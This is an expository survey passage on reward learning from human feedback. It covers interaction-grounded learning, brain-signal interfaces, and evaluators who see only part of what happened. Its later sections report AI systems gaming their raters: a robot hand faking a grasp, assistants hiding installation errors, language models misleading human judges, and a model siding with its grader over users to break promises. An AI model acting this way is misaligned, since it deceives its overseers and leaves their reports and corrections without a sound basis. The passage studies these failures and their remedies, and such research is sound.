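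Answers that fit the model better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained to judge by summed reward in the same game did so quite consistently, yet the learner did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness that Knox and colleagues had identified, which is that many reward functions produce the same preferences when people judge by summed reward. They suggest asking people in future to judge both results and decisions. A machine could then learn from the first kind of judgment that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

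These experiments could separate what people wanted from how they answered because everyone had learned the same scoring rules. Outside a game, people may answer without having a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate ambiguous or value-laden chatbot responses may form their preferences while answering, so that a reward model learns the effects of the wording, or random answers. The paper accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

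### Feedback to language models

Chatbot training has mostly used comparisons of complete single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the differences between preference models effectively disappear in this case. The differences matter again when people judge part of a long chain of reasoning. Half of a mathematical proof has not yet earned any reward, but a reader may prefer it because it seems likely to succeed. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets such preferences as regret and takes into account which policy wrote the reasoning. It reports consistent gains on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data. These gains are evidence that the method works, but a method can improve performance without correctly describing how people judge.

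Written feedback raises the further question of how far a remark is meant to apply. A user who asks a chatbot for a short explanation may reply that one fact is wrong, that an analogy from cooking would help, and that a poem would be nice too. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a language model split such a message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original task:

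- If every fully valid answer must satisfy the remark, as with the factual correction, it should change the model's default behavior.
- If only some valid answers satisfy it, as with the cooking analogy, a separate component learns when a similar refinement is appropriate.
- If it is unrelated, contradictory or unclear, as with the poem, the model should learn nothing from it.

They report strong results on two collections of feedback. But the sorting rule is another grounding assumption, and the model that applies it may misread the user.

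A misreading can do harm if the machine treats it as a firm rule. Someone who rejects a film as "too slow" may mean only that film, not every quiet drama. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) presents a method that keeps each interpretation provisional and commits to it only if repeated tests don't contradict it. In a film recommendation task, one version of the method succeeded 73 percent of the time when it could try 20 outputs and 86 percent when it could try 60. Methods that simply prompted a model with the same feedback reached at most 42 and 48 percent, respectively.

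A model could also ask what the person meant. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three language models on instructions from two speakers, only one of whom could be relied on to mean what the context suggested. Two of the models adjusted their confidence to the speaker when they had to infer part of an instruction's meaning, but this did not reliably lead to useful questions. Models either guessed with high confidence when the penalty for asking was small, or accepted the penalty to question the reliable speaker when they could have worked out the answer.

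## Learning what unknown signals mean from interaction

Asking a person what they meant helps a chatbot only if it can understand the answer. Suppose a robot's owner says "mip" after some attempts and "dap" after others, and nobody has told the robot which word means approval. Models of how people rate or correct a machine don't help here, because they rely on the designer already knowing the feedback's basic meaning.

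*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) showed that a learner can sometimes work out what an unknown signal means by acting and observing the response. It gives the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals.

### Beating a policy known to be bad

Suppose the robot puts away dishes, each of which belongs on one of ten shelves. Every round involves four things:

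- The context x is the camera image of a dish.
- The action a is the shelf the robot chooses.
- The reward r is 1 if the shelf is right and 0 if it is wrong. The robot never observes it.
- The feedback y is the sound the owner makes, which the robot records as a list of numbers.

The robot needs a policy π for choosing shelves and a decoder ψ, which turns each sound into a guess at the reward between 0 and 1. In Xie and colleagues' method, the robot looks for the policy and decoder that give the widest margin in average guessed reward over a bad policy, such as choosing shelves at random. Without this comparison, a decoder that treats every sound as approval would give every policy the highest possible average.

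Let V(π) be the share of dishes that policy π puts on the right shelf. Let g be the decoder's average guess after a success and b its average guess after a failure. The average guess under π is then

V(π) · g + (1 − V(π)) · b = b + V(π) · (g − b).

The same formula holds for the bad policy. Subtracting one from the other gives

decoded margin = (V(π) − V(bad)) · (g − b).

The decoded margin is therefore the true margin multiplied by the decoder's quality, g − b, which is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that is always wrong. Suppose a policy is right 70 percent of the time and random choice 10 percent, while the decoder's guesses average g = 0.8 after successes and b = 0.3 after failures. The average guess is then 0.65 for the policy and 0.35 for random choice. The decoded margin is 0.3, which is the true margin of 0.6 times the decoder's quality of 0.5. Even a mediocre decoder ranks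 policies correctly, as long as its quality is above zero.

The trouble is that two negative numbers also have a positive product. A robot that takes complaints for praise can earn a positive margin by putting every dish on a wrong shelf:

| Number of shelves | Success of random choice | Margin for the best policy, read correctly | Margin for the worst policy, read in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.1 | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
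| Three | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With ten shelves, the robot can easily identify the correct reading once it has enough data, but with only two, both readings fit the data equally well, so the robot cannot distinguish yes from no however much data it collects.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The learner guessed which of the ten digits an image showed, then received a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right or a handwritten 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, it named 82.2 percent of digits correctly. A learner that was told whether each guess was right reached 85.6 percent, and one that was given the correct answers reached 90.6 percent.

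Sorting the feedback pictures into two groups would have worked here too, but it doesn't work in every case. Suppose a right guess produces a picture of a 7, and a wrong guess produces any other digit at random. While the learner guesses at random, it receives each digit a tenth of the time, exactly as it would if a 3 meant approval. The learner can distinguish the 7 only because it can make a 7 appear every time by matching its guesses to the images, which no policy can do with a 3.

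### Gestures, voices and brain signals

The method depends on three conditions:

- The feedback carries information about the reward.
- Once the reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action, so y ⊥ (x, a) | r.
- Random actions mostly fail.

The derivation needs independence because it uses the same g and b for every policy.

Hand gestures usually carry information about success if the camera captures them, but they often fail the independence condition. For example, an owner who points to the correct shelf makes a different gesture for every dish, and an owner whose hands are full may nod instead.

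Xie and colleagues think independence is a reasonable assumption for a smart speaker whose user has personal words for approval and disapproval. The assumption seems less suitable for tone of voice, since an owner will probably sound more alarmed by a dropped plate than by a misplaced cup, although both are failures. People may also change how they respond as the robot improves. The trainers of the virtual dog punished a detour that they had rewarded in a dog with a worse record. If the owner's standards also rise as the robot improves, g and b change along with the policy, and the identity no longer holds.

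Brain signals clearly carry some of the necessary information. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. In *Errare machinale est*, a review of more than a decade of work, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) found consistent evidence that a computer can detect this response from a single occurrence. It is again doubtful, however, that the signals are independent of context and action. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) write that it is poorly understood how context affects how easily a computer can detect these responses. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that successive brain signals are correlated, and suggest using standard statistical methods to remove the effects of context and action before learning starts.

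Whether random actions mostly fail depends on the task rather than the signal. They mostly fail when the learner must choose among ten shelves, but not when it must answer a yes-or-no question. Even when they do mostly fail, acting randomly may be impractical. In one version of the digit experiment, the learner began with 4,000 random guesses, and few owners would let a robot handle their dishes at random that many times.

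### Feedback that contains the action

Someone using a brain interface may see a number on a screen and judge whether it is the one they had in mind. The recorded brain activity then reflects both the number and the judgment. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, show that the original method can fail badly in such cases.

In the paper's example, contexts and actions are both numbered 1 to 10, and the right action is the one with the same number as the context. The feedback is the action's number after a failure and the next number after a success, with 1 following 10. A perfect policy produces all ten signals equally often, just as random choice does, so its margin is 0 with any decoder. A policy that always chooses action 1 produces the signal "1" nine times out of ten, because it is usually wrong. If the learner's decoder mistakes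 this repeated action number for approval, the policy has a margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The paper uses a different decoder and gives 0.9, but the conclusion is the same.

The remedy is to learn a separate decoder for each action:

1. For each action a, the learner trains a function f to guess the reward from the context and a decoder ψ to guess it from the feedback. It chooses the pair with the largest covariance, E[f · ψ] − E[f] · E[ψ], which means that the two guesses tend to rise and fall together.
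2. Reversing both guesses leaves the covariance unchanged, so the learner still can't tell success from failure. It uses the fact that each action is wrong more often than right when chosen at random, and treats the rarer outcome as success.

The feedback must still not depend on the context once the reward and action are fixed. Some such condition is unavoidable. Suppose the feedback is only a video of the dish on the shelf. Anyone who knew the owner's wishes could judge success from it, but the robot could not learn those wishes from the video, because it would be the same whatever the owner wanted.

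The researchers compared the methods on 271 classification datasets, using feedback that consisted of the action and the reward. A learner that received the true reward directly was right 58.0 percent of the time, compared with 35.7 percent for the new method and 15.7 percent for the original method. The original method did worse than always choosing the same action, which requires no learning and scored 25.3 percent. On 83 of the larger datasets, the new method was right 50.1 percent of the time.

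They also simulated brain scans of a person who thinks of one of three numbers, sees the computer's guess and judges it. The new method identified the number 89.1 percent of the time with little noise in the feedback and 64.3 percent with ten times as much. The original method stayed at about 33 percent, which is chance. The simulator drew on real brain data, but no person took part, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a real person's judgments.

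### Users who signal differently

Some people click on a news story because they like it, and others because it annoys them. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Hongyu Lu and colleagues that 15 percent of the time, readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked. The paper's method lets the meaning of a signal vary between users, as long as each user reacts the same way to everything they like and the same way to everything they dislike.

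The learner tries to predict from the feedback which item it showed. If it chose among K items at random, and f(a) is the probability that the user likes item a, then

P(a | feedback) = f(a) / Σ f after approval, and (1 − f(a)) / (K − Σ f) after disapproval.

Suppose a user likes exactly one of ten items. Approval of an item raises the probability that it is the one the user likes from 0.1 to 1, while disapproval raises the probability for each of the other nine only to 0.11. The learner can therefore treat a signal as approval if it more than doubles the probability for the item shown. The learner can do this separately for each user, so one person's "mip" can mean the same as another's "dap". In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users reversed the meaning of every word, and the learner correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups.

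The rule identifies approval by its rarity. When Maghakian and colleagues applied it to data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, the learner sometimes optimized for dislikes, because people ignore most images and a dislike is about as rare as a like. It produced 34 percent more dislikes than the service's existing system. The researchers then allowed for three states (satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied) and specified that the "dislike" button was definitely negative. The new version performed about as well as the existing system, whose reward function engineers had designed by hand. The paper's discussion says the new version did better, but the differences in clicks, likes and dislikes were all within the margin of error.

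This method came without a proof that it would learn. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a modified version does. The modified version uses a gradual slope in place of a sharp threshold, which can turn a tiny error in an estimated probability into a completely wrong reward. Its total shortfall compared with the best policy grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls by a factor of about ten when the number of rounds rises a thousandfold.

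In their digit experiment, a right guess produced a picture of the next digit and a wrong guess produced a picture of the previous one, so a picture's meaning depended on context. Their better method reached 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 89.4 percent with a sharp threshold. With only four runs of each and a spread of about 4 points, this difference is little evidence that a slope works better than a sharp threshold.

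They also trained a learner to choose the best of five answers to a question, using written comments on the answers. One language model wrote the comments after being told whether to sound satisfied, and another interpreted them. The experiment shows that comments can replace ratings, but the learner did not have to work out from scratch what praise looks like, because the interpreting model had already learned English.

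*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent extension, covers tasks with several steps. The learner receives feedback only at the end, and the meaning of that feedback may depend on the context and the final situation. A new difficulty arises when the learner's actions no longer affect the feedback. For example, once a robot has smashed a bowl, its owner may make the same sound whatever the robot does next, so the robot can't tell whether the sound signals approval. The designer therefore has to specify how good or bad such situations are.

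In a simulated three-step task where the feedback was reversed 30 percent of the time, depending on the context, the learner's average reward approached 0.7, out of a best possible 0.729. The learner also learned to book restaurants and movies in two-turn dialogues by choosing a clarifying question and then a booking, and its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. The researchers built these dialogues from about 3,700 existing samples and had a language model write the wrong options, so the test used prepared choices rather than a working booking service.

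### Asking which task makes the signals consistent

Another line of work starts from a list of tasks the person might want done. Manuel Lopes, Thomas Cederborg and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer applied this approach to robots in 2011, and Jonathan Grizou later developed it with Lopes and Oudeyer. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) demonstrates the approach with a safe that opens with a four-digit code. The screen colors some digits yellow and others gray, and the user presses a button to report the color of the digit they have in mind. The buttons are unlabeled, and only the user knows which ones mean yellow.

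A simplified version has four possible digits and two buttons, A and B:

| Yellow digits | Button pressed | Meaning if the digit is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 3 | If it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | Yellow | Yellow | Gray | Gray |
| 1 and 3 | A | Yellow | Gray | Yellow | Gray |
| 2 and 3 | B | Gray | Yellow | Yellow | Gray |
| 1 and 4 | A | Yellow | Gray | Gray | Yellow |

If the digit is 1, A always means yellow and B means gray. For any other digit, A would have to change its meaning. The safe therefore learns the digit and the meanings of the buttons together. After two rounds, it could not yet have told 1 from 4, since A could have meant yellow if the digit was 1 and gray if it was 4. Grizou's method also works when users click anywhere on the screen, and he planned a version that accepts arbitrary spoken words in any language.

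The same idea can remove the calibration session that most brain interfaces require, in which users produce signals with known meanings. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, 2014) describes a first test with four users. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) improved the method, which had sometimes been overconfident, and tested it with eight users.

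Each user watched a cursor on a grid of 25 squares and knew which square was the goal. Every three seconds or so, the cursor moved or signaled that it had reached the goal, and the user silently judged whether this was right. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the response. For every possible goal, the computer did the following:

1. It labeled each past action as right or wrong for that goal.
2. It set aside one brain signal and used the others, with their labels, to learn what "right" and "wrong" responses look like.
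3. It checked how well this predicted the signal it had set aside, then repeated the test for all the signals.

The most likely goal was the one that made the signals most consistent. Until the computer was confident, it chose moves that would help distinguish the remaining possibilities. It kept the labels after reaching a goal, so it needed fewer signals for the next one.

Using the same recordings, Iturrate and colleagues simulated a system with an ordinary calibration session:

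| Average over eight users | No calibration | Simulated calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the first goal | 165 | 306, including 202 for calibration |
| Correct goals in 500 steps | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong goals in 500 steps | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The uncalibrated system's advantage comes almost entirely from the time saved on calibration, since both systems otherwise reached about one correct goal every 75 steps. However, 18 percent of the goals it chose were wrong, compared with about 2 percent for the calibrated system. Results varied widely between users. One reached 16 correct goals, and another reached only 2, along with 2 wrong ones. Users also had to keep the same goal in mind until the cursor reached it.

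### What takes the place of labels

To tell "yes" from "no", the learner needs some asymmetry between them. In Iturrate and colleagues' experiment, opposite corners of the grid were hard to distinguish because a move toward one is a move away from the other. The action that announced the goal helped, since it is wrong almost everywhere. The researchers also had the computer favor interpretations in which the "wrong" signals were stronger, because brain responses to errors are stronger on average than responses to correct actions. This gave the computer some knowledge of what the signals mean, even though nobody had labeled any recordings.

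The other methods also depend on something the designer knows, such as that random actions usually fail or that the "dislike" button is negative. The designer supplies assumptions meant to leave only one possible meaning, rather than using a grounding function to state directly what a signal is about. If the assumptions are false, the learner may settle on the wrong meaning without any sign of trouble. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, assumes a limited set of candidate tasks that includes the right one. If the owner wants a task outside that set, the most consistent candidate will still be wrong.

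It is often easier to fix one of the two unknowns. A designer can tell the robot the task and let it work out what the instructions mean, as *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes. Or the designer can fix the meaning of praise and use it to teach other words. MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues did this in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, using a simulated robot that moved between colored rooms and carried furniture and bags. Designers fixed the meanings of reward and punishment in advance and supplied the possible kinds of task. One of the researchers then gave the robot seven commands in English, along with rewards and punishments. The robot interpreted four of the commands without correction, including all three that involved moving an object it had not encountered before. With one trainer and seven commands,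 this was only a demonstration.

For the owner who says "mip" and "dap", one labeled example may be enough. With two shelves, the robot could put away dishes for years without learning which word means yes. But if the owner puts a cup on the correct shelf and says "mip", the robot can work out what each word means.

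## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Once the robot has learned that "mip" means approval, it still can't tell whether the owner approved of what it did or of what it seemed to do. Researchers ran into this problem in 2017, when they used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the hand instead learned to position itself in front of the object, where it looked from the camera's angle as if it were grasping it. The evaluators watched this on video and approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

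This is the reverse of the imitation gap, because the human observes too little and the machine learns from the human's mistakes.

### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical model of such evaluators. The machine observes everything, but the evaluator gets only some observations O(s) of the course of events s, such as a video or a log. From these the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to every course of events that might have occurred, and then judges by the average return under that belief:

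apparent return of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every course of events s′

G(s′) is the return the evaluator would give s′ if they had full knowledge of it. Suppose the owner finds a bowl missing from the table and thinks it is in the cupboard with probability 0.9 (a return of 2) and broken with probability 0.1 (a return of −8). The apparent return is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1. If the robot has broken the bowl and thrown it away, the true return is −8, but the apparent return is still 1.

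In terms of the grounding function, a rating stands for what the evaluator believes happened, but the standard method treats it as a rating of what did happen. If the same events always produce the same observations, standard training with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent returns, meaning the returns as they appear to the evaluator, up to a constant. It then optimizes the policy for the highest average apparent return.

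Lang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an AI assistant that installs two programs, the second of which needs the first. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the first program is worth 1 point. Installing the second adds 10 points if it succeeds and takes away 5 if it fails. The assistant can also turn off error messages for the second installation, in which case a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one takes away an extra point.

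If the log mentions only the first program, the assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely gives the log an apparent return of −2. A failure that appears in the log has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. If the second installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

| What the assistant does after installing the first program | True return | Apparent return |
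|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard training therefore teaches the assistant to hide its errors. With these numbers, it stops doing so only if the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6. When Lang and colleagues trained policies with a simulated evaluator, the behavior switched exactly where the theory predicted.

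### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with one that is truly best:

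- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and the policy looks better.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower and the policy is truly worse.

The assistant that hides errors is an example of deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and hidden failures occur half the time, so E⁺ is 1.5, compared with 0 if the assistant logged its errors. The definition doesn't require the machine to intend to deceive, or even to represent the evaluator's beliefs.

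Overjustification occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time, and when the log doesn't mention it, the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a failure was hidden. The assistant should stop after the first program, which has a true return of 1 but an apparent return of −4.4. Trying the second program openly has a true and apparent return of −2.5. The assistant therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting with an advisor going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

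They proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof uses a simple identity:

average apparent return − average true return = E⁺ − E⁻

The learned policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the policy that is truly best, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. That difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so either E⁺ must have risen, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ must have fallen, which is overjustification.

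The theorem assumes that the evaluator's beliefs don't depend on which policy the machine has learned. If evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, their ratings would be correct on average even if they watched nothing. Real evaluators may become suspicious after discovering a few hidden failures, but suspicion alone can replace one of the two failures with the other.

### What ratings leave open

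The standard method goes wrong partly because it assumes that evaluators observe everything. A learner that had an exact model of the evaluators' beliefs could account for their partial view. Lang and colleagues worked out how much such a learner could infer.

We can write the beliefs as a table B with one row for each possible set of observations and one column for each course of events. Multiplying B by the returns G gives the average return that the evaluator expects after each set of observations. Comparisons reveal these averages up to a constant, and nothing more. Another return function G̃ therefore fits all possible feedback equally well if and only if

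G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ.

- c is a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.
- ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs.
- im Γ contains every change that could come from changing the rewards of individual states.

Lang and colleagues call the overlap of ker B and im Γ the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant.

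For example, the owner comes home to find clean-looking bowls in the basket and believes with probability 0.8 that the robot washed them with soap, and with probability 0.2 that it only rinsed them. The owner compares this with finding the bowls still on the table, which is fully visible and has a return of 0. Three owners with very different wishes would give the same feedback:

| Owner | Return if washed | Return if rinsed | Expected return |
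|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind | 3 | 3 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3 |
| Wants soap | 5 | −5 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 |
| Much prefers no soap | 0 | 15 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 3 |

Under the usual logistic model, each owner prefers the bowls in the basket about 95 percent of the time. The robot should wash the bowls for the second owner and rinse them for the third, but it can't learn which owner it has from such comparisons, however many it sees. Adding t to the first return and subtracting 4t from the second never changes the average, since 0.8t − 0.2 × 4t = 0. Because t can be any size, a robot that guesses wrong may do great harm by the owner's standards.

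Feedback given under a different belief would help. Suppose the owner sometimes notices that the soap bottle is as full as before, and then thinks that washing and rinsing are equally likely. The expected returns become 3, 0 and 7.5, so the robot can tell the owners apart if it knows that the belief has changed.

Ambiguity can also disappear because returns are sums of rewards. In another installation example, the second program leaves no message when it installs successfully, unless the assistant turns on a detailed log that the evaluator dislikes reading. A short log may therefore mean that the assistant installed the program or skipped it. The learner can still calculate the return for skipping it, because the same states also occur in sequences of events that the evaluator can identify. It can then use the average of the two returns to work out the return for installing the program successfully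 without the detailed log.

Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs in four settings where the standard method failed:

| Setting | Standard method | Method that knows the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden; evaluator 50 percent suspicious | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| Errors can be hidden; success unlikely; evaluator 90 percent suspicious | Tries openly | Stops | Stops |
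| Success is silent; evaluator 90 percent trusting | Skips the installation | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| Success is silent; evaluator 10 percent trusting | Installs with a detailed log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

When the learner knew the evaluator's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of the four cases. The failure in the top row has the same cause as the problem with the soap. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages, so feedback determines only an average of the two returns. The learner can therefore assign too high a return to success with error messages turned off. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. Only the last two rows are evidence that the method works reliably, and in both, the learner was given a simulated evaluator's exact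 beliefs.

### Language models that convince their raters

People who rate a language model's answers may have access to all the relevant material and still lack the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning on rewards meant to imitate human judgment. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

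The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. After the training, people approved of the models' work more often, but it was hardly more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong answers and programs:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
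|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters used the full three minutes for answers both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the raters' tests despite being wrong.

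Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model being trained. By another language model's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could rarely find the right answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded good.

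Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the middle row of the table with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model showed no sign of learning to sound right at the expense of being right. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result, although in one place Chandna and colleagues say it was. They did not repeat the tests with human raters.

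In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people often have no time to check long texts. That is a reasonable way to study evaluators with a partial view, but it doesn't justify also cutting the passage for the model being trained, since the theory of Lang and colleagues is about machines that know more than their evaluators. The results for questions are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, though the results for programs are stronger. The software also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

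Other experiments have produced the same pattern more deliberately. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes one by Carson Denison and colleagues in which a language model edited a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge. The evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist.

### Following the grader or the user

A model may learn to please its evaluator without representing the evaluator, as the simulated hand probably did. It may also learn to consider what the grader, the automatic process that scores its work, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, we can't distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows the users and developers.

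Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the grader rewards one kind of behavior and users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
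3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

The documents had to mention both parties. In early trials, models that learned only what one party preferred often inferred that others preferred it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

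The researchers also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users and developers against each other or against European law.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it infers the grader wants. But the tested versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The experiment also changed the grader's supposed preferences rather than what the grader could observe. The installation example suggests what a model that follows its grader's preferences will do if it has learned that the grader reads only the log.

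### Showing evaluators more

The simplest remedy is to give evaluators the information they lack, as the white lines did in the video of the robot hand. Where full information is hard to provide, Lang and colleagues mention having evaluators judge a few cases with complete information and many with partial information. Even a few judgments from an owner who knew whether the robot had used soap would help distinguish the three owners in the table.

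Sometimes the evaluator lacks information because the relevant events haven't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't check the products' features. They scored the real benefit to the shopper as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a low price. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the average benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had this resolution, although neither did.

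Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what the shopper would do and what would come of it, and collected the ratings only afterwards. Satisfaction and real benefit now rose together. The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Another language model played the shoppers and evaluators in the main experiments, but the method also did better in a smaller study with people. It can reveal a harm, such as buying a television with the wrong resolution, only if the simulation includes it.

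Another option is to have a second model read what evaluators have no time for. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor that receives the complete record of an agent's work and looks for deception. A verifier then checks the monitor's claim and gives it a score V. This is c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a false or missed accusation. The monitor tries to maximize V, while the agent tries to maximize

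reward based on the evaluator's view − λ · V,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the installation example, hiding errors raised the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. Since half the attempts fail, a penalty of more than 2 for each hidden failure would make this unprofitable, provided the monitor caught them all.

Li and colleagues proved that an agent's best response to the best possible monitor is not to deceive, provided that the penalties outweigh what the agent can gain by deception and the verifier's scores are off by less than c/2. In tests on small language models, their method reduced deception in role-playing tasks 26.0 percent more than the best alternative. It also worked when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. The monitor still can't expose anything missing from the record, and the designers can't easily tell how much an agent might gain from a kind of deception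 they haven't discovered.

### Modeling beliefs and asking the machine

When evaluators can't see more, the learner can try to interpret their feedback in light of what they believe. If the learner had accounted for people's belief that the robot hand was holding the object, it could have attributed their approval to grasping rather than to positioning the hand in front of the camera.

The original theory requires specifying an evaluator's beliefs about entire courses of events, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that people think in features, such as how clean the bowls are and whether any are broken. If r(ω) is how much feature ω is worth, the true return is the sum over all features of r(ω) times the feature's actual strength. The rating is the same sum, but with the strength the evaluator believes each feature has. The ambiguity disappears if the beliefs people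 form after different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

Nobody has a complete list of the features people use, but Lang and Forré proved that an exact list isn't necessary. The learner can use its own features if a linear formula translates them into the human ones in a way that fits the human's beliefs. They suggest taking these features from the internal activity of large AI models, though this is so far only a theoretical proposal. In earlier work, Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns, but only when there is no ambiguity to begin with.

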